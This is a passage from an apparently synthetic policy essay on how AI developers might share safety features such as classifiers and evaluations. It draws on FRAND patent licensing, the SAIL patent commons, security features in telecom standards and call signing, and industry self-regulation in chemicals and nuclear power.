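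The ruling shows that a court can turn a vague promise into a price, and that the promise protects users from an extravagant demand. But giving the rates to three decimal places overstates their precision. Robart had no direct evidence of what pool membership was worth to Motorola, so he inferred the tripling from the fact that Microsoft paid the video pool about twice as much as it got back. Without the tripling, the Wi-Fi average would be 2.1 cents instead of 3.5. He also accepted that anything from 0.8 to 19.5 cents could count as reasonable for the Wi-Fi patents, a 24-fold range.

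Robart's method would be hard to use for AI safety. It depends on an existing market in similar licences, and the National Academies noted that it is less useful for setting rates where no patent pool exists. It also measures what an invention adds to the user's product. Wi-Fi makes an Xbox more attractive to buyers, but a safety filter that mainly benefits the public may add nothing to what customers will pay for a chatbot. A judge who followed the method closely might set a royalty near zero, which would suit developers who adopt the filter but leave its inventor with almost no income from it.

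### What the courts have settled since

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-170/13* (2015) dealt with injunctions, which are court orders to stop making or selling a product. Huawei had made a FRAND promise and then sought an injunction in Germany against ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker. The court held that a patent owner that has made such a promise can abuse a dominant position by seeking an injunction without first warning the user about the infringement. If the user is willing to take a licence, the owner must also first make a specific written offer. Arnold & Porter (2015) point out that the user, in turn, must respond promptly and in good faith, and make a counter-offer if it rejects the owner's offer.

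Hold-out was more of a concern in the British case between Unwired Planet and Huawei. JUVE Patent's *UK Supreme Court sets new standards in global FRAND litigation* dates the dispute to 2014, after Unwired Planet acquired patents from Ericsson. The UK Supreme Court's *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* records that the lower court had found two of the patents valid and essential. Huawei objected to taking a worldwide licence on the strength of British patents, but lost in August 2020. Simmons & Simmons' *Supreme Court upholds jurisdiction to set Global FRAND licence terms* (2020) explains that British courts can now make a company choose between a worldwide licence on the court's terms and an injunction in the UK. This makes hold-out much less attractive, because the patent owner no longer has to sue country by country.

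Huawei had also complained that Samsung paid a lower rate. Bird & Bird's *UK Supreme Court rules on FRAND approach in Unwired Planet and Conversant* reports that the British courts allowed a patent owner that offers everyone a fair rate to charge some licensees less, at least if the difference does not distort competition between them. "Non-discriminatory" therefore does not mean that everyone pays the same price, and a FRAND promise might not get small AI companies the same terms as Google.

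Rates have remained hard to predict. In *Optis v Apple*, a dispute over 4G patents, the High Court in London set Apple's licence fee at $56 million in 2023. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal raised the fee for the same portfolio to $502 million before interest. The European Commission had proposed in 2023 that an EU office should check whether patents were essential and suggest FRAND rates before companies went to court. In its 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Courts and private arbitrators therefore continued to set rates in Europe.

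These powers could do harm if the patent covered a safety feature. Phone makers usually give in to the threat of an injunction because they can't sell a phone without the standard, but an AI developer that lost in court could comply by switching off the classifier. An AI standards body that accepted patents would probably want owners to give up injunctions over safety features and accept money instead, as ETSI's 1993 policy would have required.

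### What a developer would have to hand over

Suppose Anthropic gave OpenAI and Google a patent licence for one of its safety features. They would be allowed to use the method but might still be unable to build a good version of it. The FRAND promise would not cover most of what else they needed, because ETSI's policy excludes trade secrets.

| What the owner has | Where it matters most | Covered by a FRAND patent promise? | Difficulty in sharing it |
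|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Any method | Yes | Little, since patent offices publish them |
| Code | Evaluation suites, interpretability tools | Not the code itself | Easy to copy, and may reveal how the owner's own systems work |
| Model weights | Classifiers | No | Attackers with a copy can practise against it |
| Training data | Classifiers | No | May contain dangerous material or customers' conversations |
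| Secret test questions | Evaluation suites | No | Lose their value if developers train on them |
| Staff know-how | All three | No | Takes the time of scarce engineers |

A rival with only a description of a classifier would have to collect examples of dangerous requests, train its own version and find out by trial and error how strict to make it. The owner could instead keep the weights private and run the classifier as a paid service, but few rivals would agree to send their users' conversations to a competitor. A neutral organisation could run the service if the owner trusted it with the weights.

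An evaluation suite is easier to share, except for its secret questions, which the owner would sensibly give to an independent tester rather than a licensee. Know-how is probably the larger obstacle to sharing interpretability tools. A tool trained on one model's internal activity generally needs retraining for another. The recipient would need the code, a lot of computing power and people who can interpret the results.

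Companies do license secrets. Marvell's agreement with ARM, one of Robart's three yardsticks, covered design instructions and know-how as well as patents, all for 1% of the price of a chip. An AI body could ask its members to license their safety know-how on FRAND terms, but that commitment would be harder to enforce than one covering patents. A buyer can read a patent before paying, but it can't judge a secret without seeing it, and then it has less reason to pay. A court would also struggle to determine whether an engineer had explained everything useful. For these reasons, companies tend to negotiate such deals individually, with partners they trust.

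At the other extreme, developers and governments already give some safety features away. Meta released the weights of Llama Guard, a classifier, in 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and Google DeepMind has published Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma models.

The share of the field that patents cover is harder to estimate. Scherer (2026) cites LexisNexis data that classify about 95% of Anthropic's patent portfolio as AI and machine learning. The data don't separate safety methods from the rest, and in practice the two overlap. For example, a way of training a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and easier to control. OpenAI pledged in 2024 to use its patents only defensively. This kind of pledge lowers the risk for a rival that wants to copy a published method, but it doesn't give the rival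 any weights, data or know-how.

### The SAIL Foundation

The AI industry set up its own patent arrangement without a standard-setting body. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, launched on 8 April 2026 with Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft on its board. Block and Figma joined as members, and eBay and TD Bank Group as board observers. Its managers describe a "shared patent commons" that would let members build AI models without suing each other or paying off outside patent owners.

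Each participant licenses its relevant patents to all the others. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes the licence as worldwide, royalty-free and non-exclusive. Participants pay $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. The licence covers foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) and their supporting software. According to Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026), the licence covers software for training models, but not hardware, user applications, user interfaces or versions of a model built for a particular field.

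SAIL's launch announcement does not mention safety features, but the licence may still cover some patents on them. A method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests looks like part of a foundation model, while a filter built into one company's customer-service app looks like an application. The licence covers only patents, so members don't have to share classifier weights or test questions. It also permits members to use each other's inventions without requiring them to, so they can ignore any safety feature that slows their work down.

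SAIL's membership is also lopsided. Scherer (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* that IBM owns about 60% of the patents that would qualify, Microsoft about 32% and Anthropic 0.3%. OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined, so two of the three companies behind the planned SAFA were outside. Scherer adds that SAIL was still looking for members in late May. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Scherer that several leading firms want to keep their tools proprietary because they are doing well with them. This fits Katz and Shapiro's model, in which firms in a strong position tend to oppose compatibility.

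Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, thinks AI patents may come to resemble standard-essential ones even without a formal standards body, because competitors will all need the same basic technology. CMS thinks standard-essential patents for AI could also result from the patent rules of CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. If those standards required a patented safety method, developers following them would have to use it, and a FRAND promise would protect them as it does companies in telecoms.

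### Pools and free licences

A conventional patent pool might suit AI safety better than separate FRAND negotiations, because a developer could pay one known fee and avoid dozens of disputes. But pools don't always attract members. Of the two pools Robart compared, the video pool worked well enough for him to treat it as a good guide to FRAND rates. The Wi-Fi pool opened six to eight years after the first Wi-Fi standard and signed up only five of at least 93 patent owners and eleven of hundreds of possible licensees. Microsoft refused to join partly because so few others had. Its expert suggested that the fees, which ran from 5 to 55 cents per unit depending on volume, may have been too high.

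Both pools also divided income mainly by patent count and paid nothing extra for better inventions. Robart worried that this could discourage companies from contributing good technology. In AI safety, the same rule would reward a developer for filing many minor patents on filters and underpay a laboratory that had made one important advance.

Standards bodies can also ask members to license their patents for free. Under the World Wide Web Consortium's patent policy, companies that join a working group agree to license their essential patents free of charge to anyone who implements the resulting standard. A member can exclude a particular patent during a limited period that starts when the group publishes its first draft. The group then learns of the exclusion early enough to try to design around the patent.

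The web's arrangement works without royalties because many of its members make their money elsewhere. The National Academies note that an owner may give a patent away if wider use of the standard helps to sell its products. Telenor, the Norwegian telephone company, contributed many of the core ideas in the video standard that Microsoft and Motorola fought over, and chose not to patent them. Frontier developers also earn their revenue from products, in their case models, and not from licensing filters, so they would give up little by making their safety patents free, as Volvo did with its seat belt. Independent laboratories would lose more, and a standards body might have to pay them through grants or a levy on its members.

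Among the arrangements in use, free licensing seems the best fit for the patents because it adds nothing to the cost of adoption. The developer would still bear the other costs and need whatever the owner had kept secret.

Patents could help more if the owners attached a safety condition to something developers already want. SAIL's members value their licence because it protects them from lawsuits over the technology that makes models more capable. A similar group could grant that protection only to companies that passed an agreed safety test. If a company failed, the group's members could sue it for infringing the capability patents. The company couldn't avoid infringement by switching off a classifier, because it would need the patented technology to build its model at all. The pressure this created would depend on whether the patents were valid and hard to avoid, and on whether companies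 such as IBM, which own most of them, were willing to go to court over another company's safety record. Withholding licences from rivals as a group would also invite an antitrust challenge.

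## Field evidence from telecoms: what happened to security features in the standards

Telecom standards include security features such as encryption and protection against false caller numbers. Calls still work without them, so firms lack the incentive they have in the compatibility game, where a product is worth much less if it doesn't follow the standard. These features are therefore the closest telecom equivalent to an AI safety filter.

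Encryption protects an operator's own customers, although few of them could tell if it was missing. Checking callers' numbers, however, mainly protects people on other companies' networks, so a phone company has the same reason to free-ride on these checks as an AI developer has on safety features.

### GSM encryption

GSM scrambles the radio link between a phone and the base station with a secret key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the late 1980s, the engineers writing the standard wanted a 128-bit key. Four of them told the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten that negotiators from Britain, and possibly from other countries, opposed the 128-bit key, according to The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014). Jan Arild Audestad of Telenor remembered the British asking for 48 bits.

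The West Germans objected because they wanted to stop East Germany from listening in. Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* gives Audestad's account of the compromise, a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero. The other 54 bits allowed 64 times as many possible keys as the British had wanted. A 128-bit key would have allowed about 19 billion trillion times as many as the compromise did.

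Thomas Haug, one of GSM's main architects, said a British delegate had told him that the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily. His account of the motive is second-hand, and all four engineers were recalling events from about 25 years earlier. But they agreed that there had been a dispute over the key, and there is no doubt that the key was short.

GSM also had a second cipher, A5/2, which its designers made even weaker for export outside Europe. Cryptographers broke it in 1999, but 3GPP did not bar it from new phones until 2007. A phone maker could not sensibly drop it alone while some networks still depended on it. The stronger European cipher, A5/1, lasted even longer. A better replacement became available in 2002, but operators had to upgrade their base stations to use it, and by the end of 2009 researchers had published practical tools for cracking A5/1. Many newer phones can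 still fall back to GSM, so an attacker who jams the newer signals may be able to exploit the old weakness.

Compatibility made the problem worse here. It did not lead to a longer key during the negotiations, and it later made the weak version hard to remove. An AI developer could replace a poor classifier much faster, because the software runs on its own servers. The negotiations are a closer parallel to AI. Governments might want AI models without certain filters for their own agencies, and a body that works by consensus could adopt a requirement too weak to be of much use.

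### What 4G and 5G leave to operators

Later standards have much stronger ciphers, but operators don't have to use all of them. *Security and Protocol Exploit Analysis of the 5G Specifications* (2018) sets out what is compulsory.

| 5G protection | What it does | Must the operator use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity protection of control messages | Reveals tampering with the messages that manage a connection | Yes, with exceptions such as some emergency calls |
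| Encryption of control messages and user data | Keeps eavesdroppers from reading them | No |
| Integrity protection of user data | Reveals tampering with what the user sends and receives | No |
| Encryption of the subscriber's permanent number | Makes it harder to track a phone by radio | No |

Phones and base stations must be able to encrypt, but the specifications also include "null" encryption, a setting that runs the encryption procedure but leaves the data readable. The 4G specifications also let the operator decide whether to encrypt. *5G Network Security Practices* (2024) describes the same null setting for the subscriber's number. The phone is supposed to encrypt most of this number with the operator's public key before sending it, but with the null setting it sends the number unencrypted.

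These options exist partly because some countries restrict encryption, and 3GPP has to allow for national regulations. They probably also make consensus easier, since a company has less reason to block a feature it can leave switched off.

*European 5G Security in the Wild* (2023) checked which security features two European operators had deployed. Neither concealed the permanent numbers that identify the SIM card and the handset, and the researchers captured both. The operators also didn't yet use 5G encryption for the first control messages. In Tarragona, Spain, user data lacked 5G encryption too, because the area had no 5G data channel. In four of one operator's access networks, phones sent a list of their radio capabilities before any security was in place.

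The score for concealing permanent numbers was therefore 0%, but the sample was only two operators. Both were running 5G radio equipment on top of their 4G networks, so the gaps came at least partly from an unfinished upgrade rather than a decision to switch something off. The researchers expected that operators further along in the upgrade might do better. Either way, these operators' customers lacked a protection that the standard included.

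Outsiders can't easily find out how common this is. According to *5G System Security Analysis* (2021), a specially equipped phone could show whether an operator encrypts its radio traffic, but checking the links inside the network would require an audit of the operator. Phone certification doesn't fill this gap, because confirming that a phone can encrypt doesn't show what settings a live network uses. An AI standard could fail in the same way if it required developers to have a classifier but let them choose how much it blocked. An auditor would need to test the product that customers use, with its usual settings.

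### How a phone company signs a call

*Robocalls* (2026) explains that telephone networks developed on the assumption that only trusted carriers would connect calls to them. Scammers exploited this by "spoofing", or displaying a number that isn't theirs, so that a call seems to come from a bank or a neighbour.

STIR/SHAKEN is a standard under which phone companies vouch for the numbers their callers display. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, developed the basic protocols. ATIS, the American partner in 3GPP, then worked with the SIP Forum, an industry association, to specify how phone companies should apply them.

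The US regulator's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (FCC, 2026) describes the procedure. A phone company first gets a token from an administrator chosen by the industry's governance authority, then exchanges it for a digital certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. When a customer makes a call, the company attaches a signed record containing the caller's number, the company's name and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows little more than where the call entered its network. The receiving company checks the signature with a public key and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

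A valid signature shows who vouched for a call, which helps trace it, but the caller may still be a scammer. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), from a company that sells call-signing software, classed 1.6% of A-graded calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-graded ones, so the grade carries some information. But phone companies grade their own customers, and the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. In May 2026 the FCC proposed banning deliberately wrong grades and the sale of better ones. An AI standards body that let developers grade their own models could expect similar problems.

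### Before and after the deadline

The industry set up the SHAKEN framework and its governing body in 2018, according to that body's own report (STI-GA, 2026). The FCC proposed to make the standard compulsory if the major phone companies had not adopted it voluntarily by the end of 2019. In December 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which ordered the FCC to require it within 18 months. FCC (2020) set the deadline at 30 June 2021 for the parts of a company's network that use the internet protocol (IP).

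The FCC first extended the deadline to June 2023 for small companies, defined as those with up to 100,000 lines. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) recounts that the agency later brought the date forward by a year for small companies without their own network equipment, because it found that they were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls. The original extension had therefore covered some of the riskiest companies. An AI standard that applied only to the largest developers could likewise exempt some of the riskiest ones.

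Since spring 2021, TransNexus has measured how many of the calls its customers receive still carry a signature. Its *June 2021 STIR/SHAKEN statistics* (2021) gives the earliest figures in the table, and its *Are SHAKEN and robocall mitigation preventing robocalls?* gives the one for July 2021. The FCC quotes the company's figures for 2024 and 2025.

| Month | Calls that arrived signed | Stage of the rules |
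|---|---|---|
| March–April 2021 | 2.9% | Deadline set a year earlier |
| June 2021 | 9.4% | Deadline on the last day of the month |
| July 2021 | 15% | First month after the deadline |
| October 2024 | 49% | Extensions for most small companies over |
| September 2025 | 38% | No major change |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | Stricter rules proposed in May |

The August 2026 figure is the highest the company has recorded. More than five years after the deadline, nearly half of the calls in this sample still arrived without a signature.

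The largest carriers adopted call signing earlier and much more widely. TNS, which analyses calls for phone companies, found that these carriers signed over half of their calls in June 2021, up from 35% at the start of that year. In 2025, 85% of the traffic between the seven largest carriers carried a verified signature, compared with only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller carriers (TNS, 2026).

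### Why older links break the chain

The signature travels in the message that sets up a call on an IP network. Many phone companies still have older equipment that uses time-division multiplexing (TDM), which gives each call a fixed slot on a line and cannot carry this message. If a call crosses even one TDM link, the signature is lost, even when the companies at both ends fully comply with the law. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) calls this the "partial deployment problem".

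Even if 80% of connections between companies use IP, only about 51% of signed calls that pass through three connections would keep their signature all the way. This assumes the connections are independent, so the share is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8.

Congress knew that the standard would not work on old networks, so the TRACED Act exempts them until a method for authenticating their calls has been developed and is reasonably available. Under the FCC's rules, a company can meanwhile either upgrade to IP or take part in the industry's efforts to find a method. ATIS had published three methods by the end of 2024. One relies on agreements between each pair of neighbouring companies, while the other two send the signature over the internet and the call over the old route. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed to treat such methods as ready and end the exemption. The proposal was still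 pending in May 2026.

Some companies may be using the exemption on purpose. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that certain companies send calls over old links to "launder their identity" from calls they have signed. Groups that commented to the FCC made a similar accusation. An innocent explanation is that companies often choose the cheapest route for a call, whatever technology it uses, and the FCC has asked for evidence on how often that happens. FCC (2026) says that the regulator's own outdated rules, including those on what carriers pay each other, also help keep the old equipment in service.

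The FCC's proposals of May 2026 would forbid companies to choose an old link when they could use a modern one. They would also require most companies to block unsigned calls that reach them over IP, except emergency and other public safety calls. This second rule would change incentives more than any deadline has, because a company's unsigned calls would no longer connect and its phone service would depend on caller authentication.

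*Robocalls* notes that the standard also can't fully authenticate calls from abroad and that robocallers have adapted to this. Canada introduced its own requirement in November 2021, but a scammer can call from a country that has none.

AI classifiers don't depend on a chain in this way, because a developer's classifier works on that developer's own model no matter what other developers do. Partial adoption therefore would not waste the effort of those who took part. But a person looking for help with a weapon could still turn to a model without a classifier, much as a scammer looks for a careless phone company.

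### What compulsion seems to have added

Signing rose about fivefold in the months around the deadline, and more than threefold again by late 2024. By contrast, the two operators in the 5G study had not deployed an optional protection for their customers' identities. This difference might suggest that companies adopt security features only when the law requires them.

TransNexus began measuring more than a year after Congress passed the TRACED Act, so its figures can't show how many companies would have signed calls without the law. The standard was also new, and adoption might have risen anyway as software became cheaper and customers complained about robocalls. The large carriers may have started early because of goodwill, the FCC's threat or better equipment. The comparison with 5G is even weaker evidence, because the features differ in cost and in whom they protect, and one of the samples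 contains only two companies. Nobody has figures from similar phone companies that had the same standard but no legal deadline, which would be needed to settle whether the law caused the adoption.

Adoption also varied widely under the same law. The share of signed calls fell from 49% to 38% in less than a year, though the rules weren't relaxed, and large carriers did almost five times as well as small ones. A legal duty was probably necessary to get most companies to sign calls for the benefit of other companies' customers, but it was not enough where the equipment couldn't carry the signature or where someone gained by removing it.

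The division of labour between industry and government may be a more useful guide for AI than the adoption figures. Engineers in industry bodies wrote the standard, Congress made it compulsory, and the FCC's rules name the ATIS documents that companies have to follow. The governance authority, STI-GA, controls the certificates and can take them away. STI-GA says the industry-run system can react quickly, but its example from 2025 is that it removed and added many phone companies in response to FCC orders. A public agency therefore often decided when the private body used this strong penalty.

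### Who gets a say

Bruno Galmar read 3GPP's specifications while working as an engineer on 3G phones from 2003 to 2005. In *Achieving Global AI Governance*, he calls 3GPP a model example of how to introduce a technology worldwide, but doubts that AI should copy it. He recalls no documents that assessed risks to society. People worried at the time about radiation from phones and masts, which safety guidelines addressed, but he did not anticipate the compulsive phone use he now sees among his students in Taiwan. He thinks an AI body with as little input from civil society could cause further social problems, including some that AI scientists have already predicted.

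A defender of 3GPP could reply that engineering bodies work because their scope is narrow. Delegates from rival companies and hostile countries can agree on a radio protocol because they can test it and don't have to agree on anything else. They could not have tested in 2003 whether smoother video would make phones addictive, and the apps people find hard to put down came from other companies. Because 3GPP works by consensus, adding participants with broader concerns would also make decisions easier to block.

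This is a good argument for leaving addiction out of a radio standard, but it works less well for security, where the engineers' choices already had social consequences. The length of the GSM key, seemingly a technical detail, determined who could listen to private calls. The British secret services apparently had a representative in the room, while people who wanted private calls had to rely on the engineers and on West Germany's fear of East Germany. A privacy group might also have lost the dispute over key length, but it could have told the public about it before 2014.

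The same problem would arise with an AI classifier. Engineers can measure how many dangerous requests it stops and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. A wider group of people should decide what error rates are acceptable, and a legislature or regulator could set those rates before the engineers write the test.

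## Studies of industry safety programmes: chemicals, nuclear power, cars and online platforms

American phone companies signed calls under a legal deadline, so their record isn't evidence of what an industry will do voluntarily. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, a carmaker and the largest online platforms all began sharing safety measures before the law required them to. Economists have studied the chemical programme most closely, and their results are mostly discouraging.

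### What Responsible Care asked of chemical companies

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The whole industry's reputation suffered because most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

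*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

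### How members compared with non-members

King and Lenox could test the programme because the US Environmental Protection Agency had collected emissions reports from both members and non-members since 1987. They studied data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Members owned roughly a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction, so that big plants didn't look bad just for being big.

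Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly in the years that followed. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but only non-members began improving faster after 1990.

King and Lenox also compared each firm with its own earlier record, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between firms. In this comparison, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, largely because few firms had joined or left during the period. They were fairly confident that the programme hadn't made its members improve faster, but much less sure that it had slowed them down.

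Companies chose whether to join, which also makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If companies that struggle to cut pollution are keener to join, members will look worse than non-members even if the programme helps them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant they were studying.

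Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has less left to do to comply with Responsible Care, so it is more likely to join. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that never faced the pressure. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of the programme's effect, as long as Dow doesn't also transfer cleaner technology from New Jersey.

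On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The draft used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. Its main estimates showed no significant effect, with a range from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

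### Why joining could make a company worse

King and Lenox suggest that the programme acted as a "smoke screen". Without it, each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and regulators or campaigners could have used the differences to identify the worst polluters. Once all the companies had adopted the same codes, they looked alike to outsiders. A careless member gained some of the reputation that careful members had earned, and could then spend less on pollution control.

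Membership also offered companies protection if they had an accident, because they could point to the codes as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. This protection mattered most to the dirtiest firms, which fits the finding that they were more likely to join. Critics may have shifted their focus to non-members, which would help to explain why those companies sped up.

An AI standards body could have the same effect if it certified developers for having safety procedures but didn't test their models. A developer with a weak classifier would get the same certificate as one with a strong classifier, and customers and journalists might stop asking about the difference.

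Responsible Care seems to have done much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again corrected for companies' choice to join. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction that would still save $180 million a year.

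Companies may have taken accidents more seriously than routine emissions because an explosion wrecks their plant and injures their workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, AI developers would cooperate more readily on protecting their models from theft than on filters that mainly benefit outsiders.

### What outside auditors changed

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can inspect and penalise companies. The association had also begun to doubt its approach. In 2005 it began requiring members to be certified by independent auditors, who visited both headquarters and plants. All members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report had credited this research with helping the programme to achieve its promise.

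Two studies of third-party certification don't support that optimism. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes elsewhere in the industry. They found no discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect either. Certification may still have had a benefit too small for these studies to detect.

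The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals. They did not set a limit on emissions, as Vidovic and colleagues explained in a 2013 draft, so a plant that polluted heavily could pass if its system was well organised. By 2002, laws and regulations also covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so the auditors may have had little to add.

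Audits of management systems sometimes work. The chemical industry's association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard, and two of the more careful studies of that standard found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others. But the chemical industry's experience suggests that independent auditors are not enough if the standard requires them to check the wrong thing. AI auditors would need to measure how often a model gives dangerous answers, which is harder than confirming that its developer has a safety committee.

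### How nuclear operators inspect each other

People who favour self-regulation usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards in addition to following stricter federal ones, and the utilities founded INPO that December. Every US utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980.

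The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to its account in *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), INPO inspects every nuclear site once every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection.

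The team analyses the plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site, where it watches operators at work and in simulators. Writing and reviewing the report takes another week or two. INPO shares useful lessons with the other plants without naming the site.

INPO grades each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. At the annual conference, its president shows the utilities' chief executives the grades for every site in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honour one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's CEO calls, "you call him back immediately."

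The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office but can't take copies. The insurer charges highly rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and it could lose its cover. No utility had left INPO when the commission reported.

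INPO normally keeps its grades from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down, but it tells the NRC about serious problems. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported widespread failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where they found employees asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the company's restart plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The oil spill commission thought this episode established INPO's authority within the industry.

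Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care had nothing comparable behind its codes.

### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. Executives credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with much of this increase. But running time mainly measures productivity, and a plant could raise it by postponing maintenance.

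*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) uses a better measure, the number of unplanned shutdowns. Most of these begin with a "scram", when control rods drop rapidly into the reactor to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts great stress on the equipment and can turn a small fault into a serious accident. The study covers 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants. It adjusts for factors such as the time since a plant last refuelled, because the risk of a shutdown varies with it.

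| Period | Average risk of an unplanned shutdown (1976–79 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1976–79, before INPO | 100 |
| 1980–85 | 80 |
| 1986–91 | 51 |

Most of the improvement came at plants that had been risky before the accident. This is roughly what should happen if inspectors concentrate on the worst performers.

The study can't show how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules and inspected plants more closely in the same years. Utilities increased their full-scale control room simulators from 12 to 71 under pressure from both organisations. David and colleagues themselves describe the reforms as led by the NRC. Camacho's article for E&E News, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), mentions 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO's work with fewer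 unexpected shutdowns, but that result came from a model of the industry.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders can't easily judge whether these criticisms are fair, because INPO keeps the grades private. The secrecy probably makes executives more candid, but it also prevents the kind of study that exposed Responsible Care.

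Nuclear utilities had several advantages that AI developers lack. Most served separate regions, so an executive who admitted a problem to the other utilities didn't lose customers to them. Their reactors were also similar and held few commercial secrets. The oil spill commission worried that drilling companies would be more reluctant to let rivals inspect proprietary technology, and the same concern applies to AI laboratories. But like the utilities, AI developers fear that one company's disaster would bring public anger and regulation on all of them.

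It is unclear whether INPO can keep covering the whole nuclear industry as new companies enter it. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of the newcomers come from Silicon Valley and have never built a reactor. An adviser to one of them said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

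Meanwhile, the NRC's chair was defending plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the regulator relies more on INPO while new companies stay out of it, some reactors could get less oversight from both. A government that cut back its own testing of AI models because a private body existed would run the same risk.

### Volvo's free seat belt

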